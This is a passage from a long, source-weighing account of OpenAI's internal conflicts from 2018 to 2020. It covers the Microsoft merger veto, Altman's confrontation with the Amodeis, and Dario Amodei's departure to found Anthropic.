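The Sutskever memos, written in autumn 2023, have a section headed "Pitting People Against Each Other", which includes an entry titled "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". In that entry, Sutskever complained that Altman had not taken a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

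In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on October 1, 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the entry and why he was faulting Altman for something Amodei had tried to do. Sutskever said he recalled faulting Altman for "not accepting or rejecting Dario's conditions". When asked if the conditions were fair, he said he did not know them precisely enough, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

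Sutskever was not a neutral judge of this, because he was OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei would presumably have been his boss if he had run all of research. Sutskever's own name is in the title of the entry. He took much of the rest of the memo from another executive, Mira Murati, and he did not say in the deposition how he knew about Amodei's demands. He admitted that he lacked the details, which suggests that Amodei made the demands to Altman in private.

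Still, Sutskever's testimony is useful because it doesn't help either side much. He wrote the memo to get Altman removed, so he had reason to portray Amodei as the victim of Altman's scheming. Instead, he described Amodei as making demands that a competent chief executive would have refused. Hagey and Jin's account is consistent with this. In it, Amodei first wanted Brockman kept from power and then kept off the most promising project, and wanting him dismissed would have been a further step.

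Neither the title nor the testimony shows when the demands were made. They could date from the bargaining of 2018, the months before the 2019 promotion, or the end of 2020, when Amodei's final conditions for staying again concerned Brockman. If they came late, they are weak evidence of what Altman had promised at the start.

The entry also suggests a less sinister explanation for Altman's incompatible commitments. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had at times been too much of a people pleaser and too averse to conflict. When a valued researcher wants a co-founder dismissed, a manager like that avoids giving a clear answer, because he would lose the co-founder by agreeing and might lose the researcher by refusing. Both men then go on believing that they may get their way. Amodei could reasonably feel misled even if Altman never told him anything false, and Brockman could feel the same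 if he learned that Altman had not ruled out dismissing him.

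## The Microsoft investment and the promise to help a rival, 2019

OpenAI could not build AGI on donations. It took in about $33 million in 2017, mostly gifts, according to a tax return described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Its founders already thought they needed billions, and Musk kept saying so after he left the board. In December 2018 he told Altman that OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to DeepMind without a dramatic change, and that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

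Investors had that much money, but they would want something in return. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned in January 2018 that building a product would draw OpenAI away from research and that investors might push it in the wrong directions. In a July 2019 announcement that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead of building a product. OpenAI released its own product about a year later.

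### How the capped-profit company worked

In August 2018 Altman sent Musk draft terms for a new company, OpenAI LP. It would be a limited partnership, whose investors share the profits but do not run the business. The nonprofit would be in charge, and its directors would owe their duties to the nonprofit, not the investors. The terms put the mission before profit and began with a warning that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." Altman wrote that he did not expect to take any equity. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, read the draft and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure."

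OpenAI announced the partnership on March 11, 2019. The judge in Musk's lawsuit described what followed in a January 2026 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the partnership. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The total cap was "north of $250 billion", so even if the partnership earned $200 billion for its backers, the nonprofit would not yet receive a share.

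The cap makes more sense if one takes the founders' hopes literally. A company that could automate most of the world's work might earn many trillions of dollars, of which $250 billion would be a small part. For any lesser success, the cap hardly limited anyone. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, pointed out in a July 2019 email, before her company's investment became public, that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies. "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", she wrote in the email, which GeekWire quoted.

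### Karnofsky's vote

Holden Karnofsky, a director and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected to the new structure because he thought it severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the *New Yorker* passage that thezvi reproduced. His objection had some merit, because the nonprofit was handing over nearly everything it had in return for control and a claim on profits above a very high cap.

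Karnofsky had apparently disliked the idea of a for-profit OpenAI for some time. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, told him that Altman had described Karnofsky as "irked by the move to for-profit" and possibly willing to give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The account is secondhand, but neither Zilis nor Altman had an obvious reason to invent it.

Notes from the time record his vote as a no, but the minutes show an abstention, entered after a board lawyer warned about his dissent. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the vote was changed, apparently without his consent, and called the change a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI relies on the minutes and on several employees who remember him abstaining.

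The minutes can't settle the matter, because the accusation is that they are wrong. The employees' memories are better evidence for OpenAI, though the magazine did not name the employees or say whether they were in the room. The notes and the minutes could also both have been written honestly. Karnofsky might have voted no and then agreed to abstain after hearing the lawyer's warning, in which case the two records describe different moments of one meeting. The accusation depends on whether he agreed to abstain, and the passage includes no statement from him on that point. Amodei was not a director, and there is no basis for counting the unattributed notes among his.

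### What Microsoft got for $1 billion

Microsoft was reluctant to invest at first. In 2017 it declined to supply the computers for OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2, because OpenAI wanted too large a discount. Early in 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI). By June 2019 he had studied how far Microsoft was behind Google and become "very, very worried". Bill Gates still preferred that Microsoft develop AI itself, but Scott and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided to invest.

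Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal on July 22, 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, and could receive up to $20 billion in profits, or twenty times its investment. It would build OpenAI a supercomputer and be its only supplier of cloud computing. It also got an exclusive license to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

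Some of the terms favored OpenAI's mission. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the first agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it.

But Microsoft could block certain decisions without a board seat. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court filings, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. A major decision needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed more than half the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so its vote alone determined whether the limited partners approved.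 If the whole $1 billion counts toward that share, the other limited partners had contributed about $176 million in total.

The right formally belonged to all the limited partners, as Microsoft's Michael Wetter testified at the trial. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, thought Musk's lawyers were foolish to make an issue of the right, since Microsoft had paid more than Musk and had less control than he had wanted. That is a fair answer to Musk, but it doesn't address Amodei's complaint, which concerned one particular power that Altman had allegedly promised not to give away.

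The right Microsoft got in 2019 also gave it leverage in 2025. Wetter testified that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to replace the capped-profit company that year. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the change, in an agreement that left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the new company and rights to its technology through 2032. By then Microsoft had also invested some $13 billion, which gave it further leverage.

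### Did fears about GPT-3 delay the money?

Amodei's teams may have held up the investment. A former OpenAI executive told The Information that in 2019 the safety team feared GPT-3 might already amount to AGI, and that this fear delayed Microsoft's $1 billion by months. In the Chinese translation published by 凤凰网, the executive compares the safety team to a priesthood, and its caution exasperates colleagues who wanted the new business to move quickly.

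The question mattered commercially because Microsoft was buying rights to technology short of AGI. If GPT-3 counted as AGI, the most valuable thing OpenAI was about to make might fall outside the deal. The worry looks excessive now, since GPT-3 was far from AGI, but nobody had seen a language model of that size. The translation's introduction dates the worry to before training began, while its main text says only that training was not yet complete.

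The dates are consistent with a delay but do not confirm one. By April 2019, Altman was asking to talk to Musk about Microsoft's investment, which was announced three months later. But in June Scott was still arguing for the investment, and Hood was commenting on the profit cap eight days before the announcement, so Microsoft's own deliberations could explain much of the wait. The safety team may well have slowed things down, but the claim that it delayed OpenAI by months comes from one unnamed executive, who seems to have resented the team.

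### Amodei's demands and the confrontation over the text

Amodei had already tried to limit what the for-profit side could do. In 2018, according to 凤凰网, he proposed that any company or government wanting access to OpenAI's AGI should have to respect democratic and human-rights norms. Other managers objected that OpenAI was in no position to judge governments, and the proposal failed.

Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal. The first was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, the Charter's promise to help a careful rival that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. Altman agreed to that demand. The other demands are not public.

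In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that someone had added a provision giving Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled that at that point "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." He raised the provision with Altman, who told him it wasn't in the contract. Amodei pointed to the passage and read it aloud, then made another colleague tell Altman directly that it was there.

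Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this, which is weaker than a denial. Thezvi corrected "doesn't remember" to "claims he does not remember". Seven years is a long time, but a colleague reading a contract aloud to prove him wrong would be fairly memorable.

The magazine did not say whether the scene comes from the notes or from later interviews. In its next sentence, it says the notes "describe escalating tense encounters", which suggests that they include this confrontation too. The provision is better documented. The OpenAI memo that lists mergers among the major decisions is also dated June 2019, and it emerged from a lawsuit to which Amodei was not a party. Amodei was therefore right about the substance of the contract, but the filings don't show what Altman said about it.

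### What a veto over mergers could block

A hypothetical case shows why the provision alarmed him. Suppose a careful laboratory, Alpha, has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI is a year behind. OpenAI's directors decide it is time to keep the promise. The surest way is to merge with Alpha, which would give Alpha OpenAI's researchers and models and leave no second team that could restart the race.

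Microsoft now has to approve the merger. Suppose it thinks an independent OpenAI has a one-in-five chance of eventually paying the full $20 billion, making its stake worth $4 billion on average, and Alpha can offer only $2 billion for it. Microsoft would also lose a large cloud customer. Nadella testified that his company's responsibility was to its shareholders, who would want him to refuse this offer. Microsoft could then block the merger even if the nonprofit's directors, whose duty was to humanity, voted for it unanimously. The veto seems to have covered the partnership rather than the nonprofit, but the nonprofit had moved its staff and technology into the partnership and had little else to merge.

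OpenAI could still do a lot for Alpha without merging. It could stop training competing models, share its safety research and lend Alpha some of its people. If OpenAI really stopped, Alpha could spend six months testing its system without fear of losing the lead. The clause was meant to relieve that fear. In the published wording, OpenAI promises only to "stop competing with and start assisting" the other project. The clause doesn't mention a merger, although people at OpenAI evidently called it the merge-and-assist clause.

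Help of this kind would be less secure than a merger, because OpenAI could much more easily change its mind and resume the race. Microsoft's exclusive license might limit which models OpenAI could share. OpenAI would also hesitate to shut down work Microsoft was paying for, since it needed Microsoft for its computers and its next investment. Knowing this, Alpha's leaders might trust a promise to stop less than a merger, and so might still skip the test.

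In this example, the veto removed the strongest way of keeping the promise and left a weaker one. That is hard to reconcile with "eighty per cent" as a measure of the Charter's text, because the clause is one commitment under one of the Charter's four principles. The veto did not stop OpenAI from pursuing safety research or cooperating with other institutions. The remaining approval rights somewhat strengthen Amodei's case, because an outside investor could also block OpenAI from changing its structure or dissolving, but no reasonable count reaches eighty per cent even with them included.

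Amodei was probably talking about the clause's importance. He had put it above every other safety demand, and if he believed that a late race to AGI was the greatest danger, the promise to end such a race could easily be most of what the Charter was worth to him. To reach 80 percent, he would also have to think that stopping without merging was nearly useless, which is defensible but not obvious, so the remark makes more sense as an angry estimate of what he had lost.

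### Why Altman might have denied it

Altman may have lied. He had accepted Amodei's first demand, but the contract undercut it, and if he had admitted this as the deal was closing, he could have lost either Microsoft's money or the head of his most promising research. It would have been a strange lie, though, because Amodei had the contract and could expose it within a minute.

Altman could have made an honest mistake. If the contract gave the power to a vote of limited partners weighted by contribution, as GeekWire describes, the relevant paragraph need not have said that Microsoft could veto a merger. A reader would have had to work that out from the list of major decisions and Microsoft's 85 percent. The same wording would have given no small investor a veto, and a busy chief executive could have taken it for routine protection of the partners. This would explain why Altman denied it at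 first, but not why hearing the passage read aloud failed to convince him, so that Amodei needed a colleague to confirm it. It would also mean that Altman had not checked the contract against the demand Amodei cared about most.

The two men might instead have disagreed about what the provision did. Altman could have thought the promise was safe because OpenAI remained free to stop and assist. He might have said something like "there's nothing in there that blocks merge-and-assist", which Amodei heard as a denial that the clause existed. Altman defended the deal in similar terms in October 2020, when he told Musk by text message that Microsoft seemed the best way to get the billions OpenAI needed "with the least compromise", and that OpenAI kept its autonomy to release its own work. But a disagreement about the provision's effect would not end with a colleague confirming that it was in the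 text. This reading can be right only if Amodei's account left out the actual argument.

If the account is accurate, the colleague's part in it is the strongest evidence against Altman, because it suggests that Altman kept denying the provision after hearing it. He may have made an honest mistake if he was distracted or thought Amodei was misreading the contract. Either way, Altman had agreed to protect the clause and then allowed a term that weakened it, which Amodei had to find himself. The colleague could probably say whether Altman was lying or confused, but the published passage does not name the colleague.

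## The accusation that the Amodeis were plotting against Altman

Some months after the argument over the Microsoft contract, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room at OpenAI's office. Published accounts differ on whether he accused them of plotting against him or only of playing politics. In two of them, he denied within minutes that he had said what they had just heard.

Hagey and Jin place the meeting a few months after November 2019, when Altman told the board of Amodei's promotion, and describe it just before the peer reviews of March 2020. It therefore probably happened between January and early March 2020. The location fits those dates, because the pandemic sent San Francisco's office workers home in mid-March. Farrow and Marantz say only that the meeting came months after Amodei found the merger provision in June 2019.

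### What each account says

| Point | Amodei's notes, as *The New Yorker* reported them | Hagey and Jin | Altman's reply to the magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge | The Amodeis had been plotting a coup | They had encouraged colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him | He accused them only of "political behavior" |
| Where Altman got it | "Good authority", from a senior executive | Another top executive | Nothing printed |
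| What the executive said when Daniela brought her in | She denied having said anything | She had no idea what Altman was talking about | Nothing printed |
| Altman's retraction | Comes from a person briefed on the exchange, not from the notes | He denied that he had said it | The exchange was "not quite his recollection", in the magazine's paraphrase |
| The Amodeis' reaction | Daniela "lost it" | Both denied the charge, and later shouted at him | Nothing printed |

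Altman's short reply confirms that he accused both siblings of something improper. In the passage that thezvi reproduced, he doesn't dispute that an executive came in and contradicted him. That proves little, since the reporters gave his side one sentence and may have left out the rest.

In both the notes and the *Journal*, Altman attributes the charge to an executive, Daniela fetches her, and the executive doesn't back him up. But "coup" may be the magazine's word, and only Hagey and Jin mention the board. The best-known lines of the scene, Altman's "I didn't even say that" and Daniela's "You just said that", come from someone who was briefed on the exchange and so presumably didn't hear it. That person could be right that Altman backed down but wrong about the words.

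The three versions of the charge could all describe the same remark. If the Amodeis were getting colleagues to complain to the board, Altman might have seen that as the start of a coup or called it political behavior. The *Journal*'s version is probably the closest to what he said, because it is the most specific and the other two could be loose descriptions of it.

### What Altman denied

Altman denied having said "that," but it is unclear what "that" referred to. If he had complained about political behavior and Daniela had taken him to mean a coup, his denial could have been honest.

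The sequence of events doesn't fit this explanation well. In Hagey and Jin's account, Altman issued his denial right after the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about, so he seems to have been denying that he had named her as his source. A misunderstanding about the word "coup" wouldn't explain that. It is also hard to see how Daniela could have known whom to fetch unless Altman had identified the executive.

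The executive's denial is weaker evidence against Altman than it first appears. She may have told him in confidence that the Amodeis were stirring people up, then denied it, as many people would, when Daniela summoned her without warning and asked her about it in front of both siblings. She might instead have made a milder complaint, which Altman then exaggerated, in which case she could truthfully deny his version. Or he might have invented the source, perhaps to see how the Amodeis would react. Neither account names her. She could say which of these happened, but if it was the first, she would have to admit that her denial was false.

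Altman's retraction counts against him more. If he was protecting a confidential source, he could have refused to say where he had heard the accusation. Instead, according to the *Journal* and the person briefed on the exchange, he denied saying something two people had just heard him say. He reportedly did much the same in the argument over the Microsoft contract.

The Amodeis described Altman's tactics to those around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, as reported by Nolan (2025) in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Gaslighting means making people doubt their own memory or perception, and the Amodeis might well have used the term for a man who denied what he had said. But Nolan doesn't connect the phrases to this meeting or to any other particular incident.

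### Whether the sources are independent

As far as the accounts show, only four people heard any of the conversation, and the executive missed the beginning. Everything published about it must ultimately come from those four. Dario wrote the notes, and the person briefed on the exchange very possibly heard about it from one of the siblings. Hagey and Jin don't say who described the scene to them.

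Some evidence suggests that the *Journal* did not rely on Dario's version alone. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* identifies Hagey as Altman's biographer, so she presumably had sources on his side. Her article also gives a different charge from the one in the notes and includes details, such as the executive's sex, that the magazine's passage lacks. If both teams of reporters had worked from the same document, they would probably agree on what Altman had accused the siblings of.

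Even so, the *Journal* tells the scene from the Amodeis' side and includes no reply from Altman. Counting the notes, the briefed person and the *Journal* as three witnesses would be a mistake, because they may all rely on two people, a brother and sister who surely discussed the meeting afterwards. Altman's admission that he accused them is the strongest independent confirmation, but it covers only the beginning of the story.

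### Was there anything behind the suspicion?

Employees were allowed to complain to OpenAI's directors. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a summary of Hao's book in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志, mentions that staff could talk to the board at office hours, which lapsed during the pandemic. They were presumably still running when Altman confronted the Amodeis. A nonprofit's directors are supposed to supervise its chief executive, and they can't do that if he is their only source of information. Encouraging colleagues to speak to the directors could be reasonable, a campaign to get rid of Altman, or both.

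The most direct evidence of a campaign comes from *The New York Times*. Shortly after the 2023 firing, *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* reported an earlier attempt to remove Altman. In the passage Willison quotes, a senior scientist went to the board with other researchers "to try to push Mr. Altman out", failed, and then left to form Anthropic. The *Times* cited three people familiar with the attempt. The passage doesn't name the scientist, but the description fits Amodei better than anyone else.

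The *Times* dates this to 2021, which can't be right if the scientist was Amodei, because OpenAI announced his departure in December 2020. The error is understandable, since Anthropic began in 2021, but it suggests that the reporters or their sources were imprecise about the sequence. The sources were also talking during a crisis. Altman's supporters could use the story to present the firing as the safety faction's second try, while his critics could use it to show that the board had ample warning.

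In Hao's milder account, as summarized by 中国企业家杂志, several people, including Amodei, separately told the board of their doubts about Altman. They felt he had made major decisions before anyone had discussed them properly, and that they had less say than they had expected. The summary doesn't mention any of them asking the board to dismiss anyone. It dates the complaints to after September 22, 2020, when Microsoft announced its exclusive license to GPT-3. Hao drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees.

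The two reports may describe the same conversations. If several senior researchers tell a director that they can't trust the chief executive, the director may reasonably conclude that they want him gone, even if nobody says so. The word "separately" is some evidence against a coordinated campaign, though people can coordinate and still go to the board one at a time.

Amodei therefore probably complained to the board about Altman before he left, and he may have wanted the board to remove him. But by Hao's account, the complaints came at least six months after the confrontation, and the *Times* links the attempt to remove Altman to Amodei's departure. Neither report shows that the Amodeis were organizing complaints in early 2020. Altman's accusation may even have contributed to the later complaints by convincing the Amodeis that they could not settle anything with him directly.

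In November 2026 the *Times* published a long profile of Amodei. The Chinese technology site APPSO summarized it under a headline that uses an expression for forcing a ruler from his throne, but the text of APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) describes no such attempt. According to two people the *Times* consulted, Amodei repeatedly told Altman that he would resign unless Altman kept Brockman away from the GPT work. Such an ultimatum puts pressure on a chief executive but assumes he will stay in his job.

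The profile helps explain why Altman might have suspected Amodei of wanting more power. In December 2018, the researcher Joshua Achiam told Altman that Amodei should not become OpenAI's chief ethics officer. Achiam thought that people with different views, preferably including outsiders, should share the task, because a head of research who also policed ethics would be judging his own work. In a later argument about it, Amodei raised his voice and insisted that nobody was better suited to the post. This shows considerable confidence in his own judgment and, oddly for a man so worried about concentrated power, an unwillingness to see why others might want a check on him.

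Amodei was also doing things that would have looked like preparation if Altman had known about them. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's summary of a September 2026 *Atlantic* article by Kevin Roose, reports that in the years after the "countries plan" Amodei began recording the times when he thought Altman had misled him. Someone building a case for the board would do this, but so would someone who no longer trusted his boss. According to 中国企业家杂志, even other executives could not open his team's private channels and documents. Colleagues outside the group could see that it was meeting but not what it was discussing.

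Some of that discussion was about leaving OpenAI. In 2019 Amodei considered moving to DeepMind, and his colleague Jared Kaplan suggested that they take the safety-minded researchers and start a company instead, according to 龙. If Altman heard a distorted account of this, he might have mistaken a plan to leave for a plan to remove him. No source says that he heard about it, but such a rumor would explain how he could sincerely suspect a plot even if there was none.

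量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, reports that managers suspected Amodei of using safety to gain control over decisions, while he thought they would abandon any safety measure that got in the way of business. A former colleague recalled that he habitually presented his preferences as moral ones, so that anyone who disagreed seemed not to care about safety. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that Amodei saw Altman's misdirection as immoral behavior that could endanger humanity, though others might have seen an ordinary Silicon Valley executive. If Amodei believed that, he would have had a strong reason to want a different chief executive.

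Dario also had a reason to hesitate, because Altman's most likely successors were Brockman and Sutskever, whom he had wanted kept from power in 2018. Unless he could get the job himself or find an outsider to take it, removing Altman might have left him working for people he trusted even less. Another difficulty was that Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, sat on the board. The Amodeis hardly needed a letter-writing campaign to be heard by a director, but Karnofsky could not easily have led a move against Altman on his relatives' word alone. Complaints from other employees would have been much more useful to him. Altman may have realized this, which would make his accusation, as the *Journal* reported it, more understandable but no more accurate.

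### The peer reviews of March 2020

By March 2020 OpenAI's executives were on such bad terms that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman wrote a long one about Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it to Altman before submitting it, and Altman called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered with a long, point-by-point rebuttal. The fight grew so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw his review from her file.

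Brockman had a personal reason to resent Daniela's use of authority, since she had kept him off the language project. But he wasn't alone in finding the safety-minded staff obstructive. Later in 2020, after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a manager on the commercial side complained that meetings with them seemed to follow a manual for sabotaging an organization, according to 中国企业家杂志. The staff reopened settled decisions, quibbled over wording and kept asking questions. One message from a product employee could draw dozens of worried replies. These complaints suggest that Brockman was describing a real frustration, but they concern a whole group at a later date, so they don't show that Daniela abused her authority.

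The same behavior looks different to someone who thinks the product may be dangerous. The first version of GPT-3 that customers could use had no content filter, and the safety team wanted to fix that before the company promoted it more widely. People who want to release a product will see a process that lets someone delay it as bureaucratic. Whether Daniela was abusing her power depends on which processes she created and what she used them to stop, but Hagey and Jin's account gives no examples from either document.

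Altman's part is easier to judge. A chief executive can properly read one executive's review of another, and his comment may have been his honest opinion. But if the confrontation took place that winter, he was in a poor position to call the review fair, because he had accused Daniela of plotting against him only weeks earlier. He was now privately endorsing a harsh attack on her by her main opponent, when he could have told Brockman to send it without comment or to discuss it with her first.

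## Why Amodei left and founded Anthropic

### The exit

In late 2020, while OpenAI's staff were working from home, a group of them formed around Amodei to plan their own company. Hagey and Jin report in a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by To Vima, that Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he answered to the board instead of Altman and did not have to work with Brockman.

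Amodei had reported to Altman since his promotion in 2019. Under the new terms, Altman would have remained chief executive but had no authority over Amodei, who led OpenAI's most important research, and the directors would have had to settle any dispute between them. Amodei would also have been able to tell the directors regularly what he thought of Altman. Altman was unlikely to welcome this as a formal arrangement, because he had accused Amodei of something close to it earlier in the year.

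The condition about Brockman was broader than Amodei's earlier threats to resign, which according to APPSO concerned only the GPT work. To meet it, Altman would have had to dismiss a co-founder or keep him away from much of the company.

Neither condition mentions safety. Hagey and Jin may have left out other terms, and Amodei may have wanted the new reporting line mainly to protect safety decisions. But in 2019 he had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and no published account mentions a new list in 2020. He may also have already decided to leave and named terms he knew Altman would refuse.

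Daniela led the exit negotiations, working with the group's lawyers. She had often eased tensions between her brother and Brockman, according to 凤凰网, but she and Brockman had fought bitterly over their reviews that March. Hagey and Jin don't report what the two sides negotiated, or whether the founders agreed to limit what they would say afterwards.

OpenAI staff learned at a meeting in December that Amodei was leaving, and the company announced it publicly on December 29. Within weeks he, Daniela and nearly a dozen others had left. Seven of them founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Few people could get vaccinated yet, so they met in backyards, masked and six feet apart.

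### The memo on market and public-good companies

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types, market and public good. According to Hagey and Jin, he described OpenAI as a market company, one that expects to make the world better by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

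A public good is something that people benefit from whether or not they paid for it, and markets tend to produce too little of it. Suppose a safety technique costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of ten laboratories, or $30 million in total. A laboratory that develops the technique and publishes it gets back only $3 million. A company that cares only about profit won't do the work, even though the laboratories as a group would gain from it.

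Amodei later applied this reasoning to interpretability research. In a March 2025 Council on Foreign Relations talk, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic had funded interpretability for about four years when it had no commercial value. Anthropic published the results because he considered them "a public good that benefits everyone."

Hagey and Jin don't say what the 75 percent measured. It could have been spending, staff or research time. The market share was presumably meant to pay for computing power. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology for *The Making of Dario Amodei* in 2025 that he had expected "a very interesting research lab". Amodei had promised him a very small company, but Schmidt said it had become a large and normal one.

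Big Technology also describes the memo as a comparison of "M" and "P" companies, and cites it as an example of the long documents Amodei wrote at OpenAI, which some colleagues found inspirational and others heavy-handed. Two publications therefore confirm the memo existed, but only Hagey and Jin give the proportions and date it to his final weeks.

The memo is separate from the notes and gives a different account of what was wrong at OpenAI. In the notes, Amodei blames Altman himself, which implies that a more honest chief executive might have fixed the problem. The published parts of the memo don't mention Altman's character. They attribute the problem to the kind of company OpenAI had become, which an honest chief executive could also have led. Amodei may well have believed both accounts. But he could discuss the second with colleagues without calling anyone a liar, and for years his public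 explanations were similar.

### What the founders have said in public

OpenAI gave the first public explanation in a friendly notice in December 2020. It said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research." It quoted Amodei telling staff, "I want to thank Sam and thank everyone," and adding that they shared the goal of safe AGI. Altman said he looked forward to working with the new project for years to come. Amodei's private notes suggest that he was being much more polite than he felt.

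In March 2022, Dario and his sister Daniela discussed Anthropic's founding on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in an episode titled *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. Daniela said the founders had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed on AI research and safety. Dario said they expected larger models to be a big part of the path to AGI and wanted to do safety research with that in mind. He added that they had been making this bet inside a larger organization and concluded that it would be better to have one that made all its strategic decisions around it. Neither complained about OpenAI's leaders.

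Dario gave much the same explanation in July 2023, in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said his group had believed more strongly than most of OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that this alone would not give them good values. He added that the members of the group "really trusted each other", but did not name anyone they distrusted.

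Amodei was more pointed by November 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said it was false that he had left because of the Microsoft deal, and denied that he had objected to commercialization. He said the question was how to do these things cautiously and honestly. He wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting", which is close to the complaint of Altman's critics. He was more guarded about the people involved, saying "You might think they're dishonest. Who knows?" and calling questions about who trusts whom "profoundly uninteresting".

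In the March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously," meaning the safety and the wider effects of the technology. He said he wouldn't go into the reasons in detail. Four months later he gave Big Technology one of them, saying that a company's leaders "have to be trustworthy people" and that anyone working for a person who is insincere and dishonest is "just contributing to something bad."

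He went further in June 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him for *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said he and OpenAI's leaders had valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic also disagree with him and with one another. He said it was very hard to stay when he felt he couldn't trust someone and saw "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". He saw no point in arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

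Daniela Amodei has described the departure more gently. In a 2026 interview at Stanford, she said the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something" (McDowell, 2026). She said they had a vision that put safety and responsibility first, and it seemed easier to build it in a new company.

In 2022 and 2023, Dario attributed Anthropic's founding to a view about safety that the founders held more strongly than their colleagues at OpenAI. By 2026 he was saying that a disagreement of this kind would not have made him leave. He had also gone from describing what his group believed to judging the character of the people they left behind, although in the June interview he still avoided naming Altman when he alleged dishonesty.

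The notes are good evidence that Amodei didn't come up with the trust explanation only after OpenAI became a major competitor, because they record his distrust while he still worked for Altman. The *New Yorker* article didn't prompt the explanation either, since he had told Big Technology much the same nine months earlier. Competition may still have affected his timing. Anthropic markets itself partly as trustworthy, so by 2025 he had more to gain from making his distrust public.

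### Safety and commercialization

Some evidence of a real dispute about safety comes from outside Amodei's circle. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman told *The New Yorker* his vibes "don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff". The 2020 farewell notice also shows a difference in approach. In it, OpenAI put research, product and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati, and made safety a key part of her job. Murati said OpenAI would learn about safe deployment by using its models carefully in products. At about the same time, Amodei was proposing that three quarters of the effort go to work the market wouldn't pay for.

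Others who cared about safety left later without having been involved in Amodei's quarrels. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products", as Nolan reported. But he was describing the company after ChatGPT, and it had changed a lot since 2020.

The notes show Amodei defending the merge-and-assist clause while he was still at OpenAI, so his concern about it predates any need to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI. But they don't show that he opposed building or selling powerful models. He led GPT-3, for which OpenAI gave him 50 to 60 percent of its computing power, according to Big Technology, and he told Fridman that he had helped commercialize it. His denial about Microsoft also fits the record fairly well. In 2019 he objected to a veto over mergers and to what Altman told him about it, but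 he stayed for another year and a half.

A general objection to commercial AI can't explain why Amodei left OpenAI, because he then founded another commercial AI company. OpenAI's spokesperson fairly pointed out to Big Technology that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic." By then Anthropic had raised $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google.

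A narrower disagreement about how carefully to do these things could explain why Amodei left. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. This is his own account of his company, but the delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal, and it was a kind of decision he had not been able to make at OpenAI.

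### Distrust of Altman

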